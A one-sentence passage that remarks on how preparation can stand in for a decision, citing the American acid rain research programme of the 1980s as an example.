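Preparation can also become a substitute for a decision, as the American research programme on acid rain did in the 1980s.
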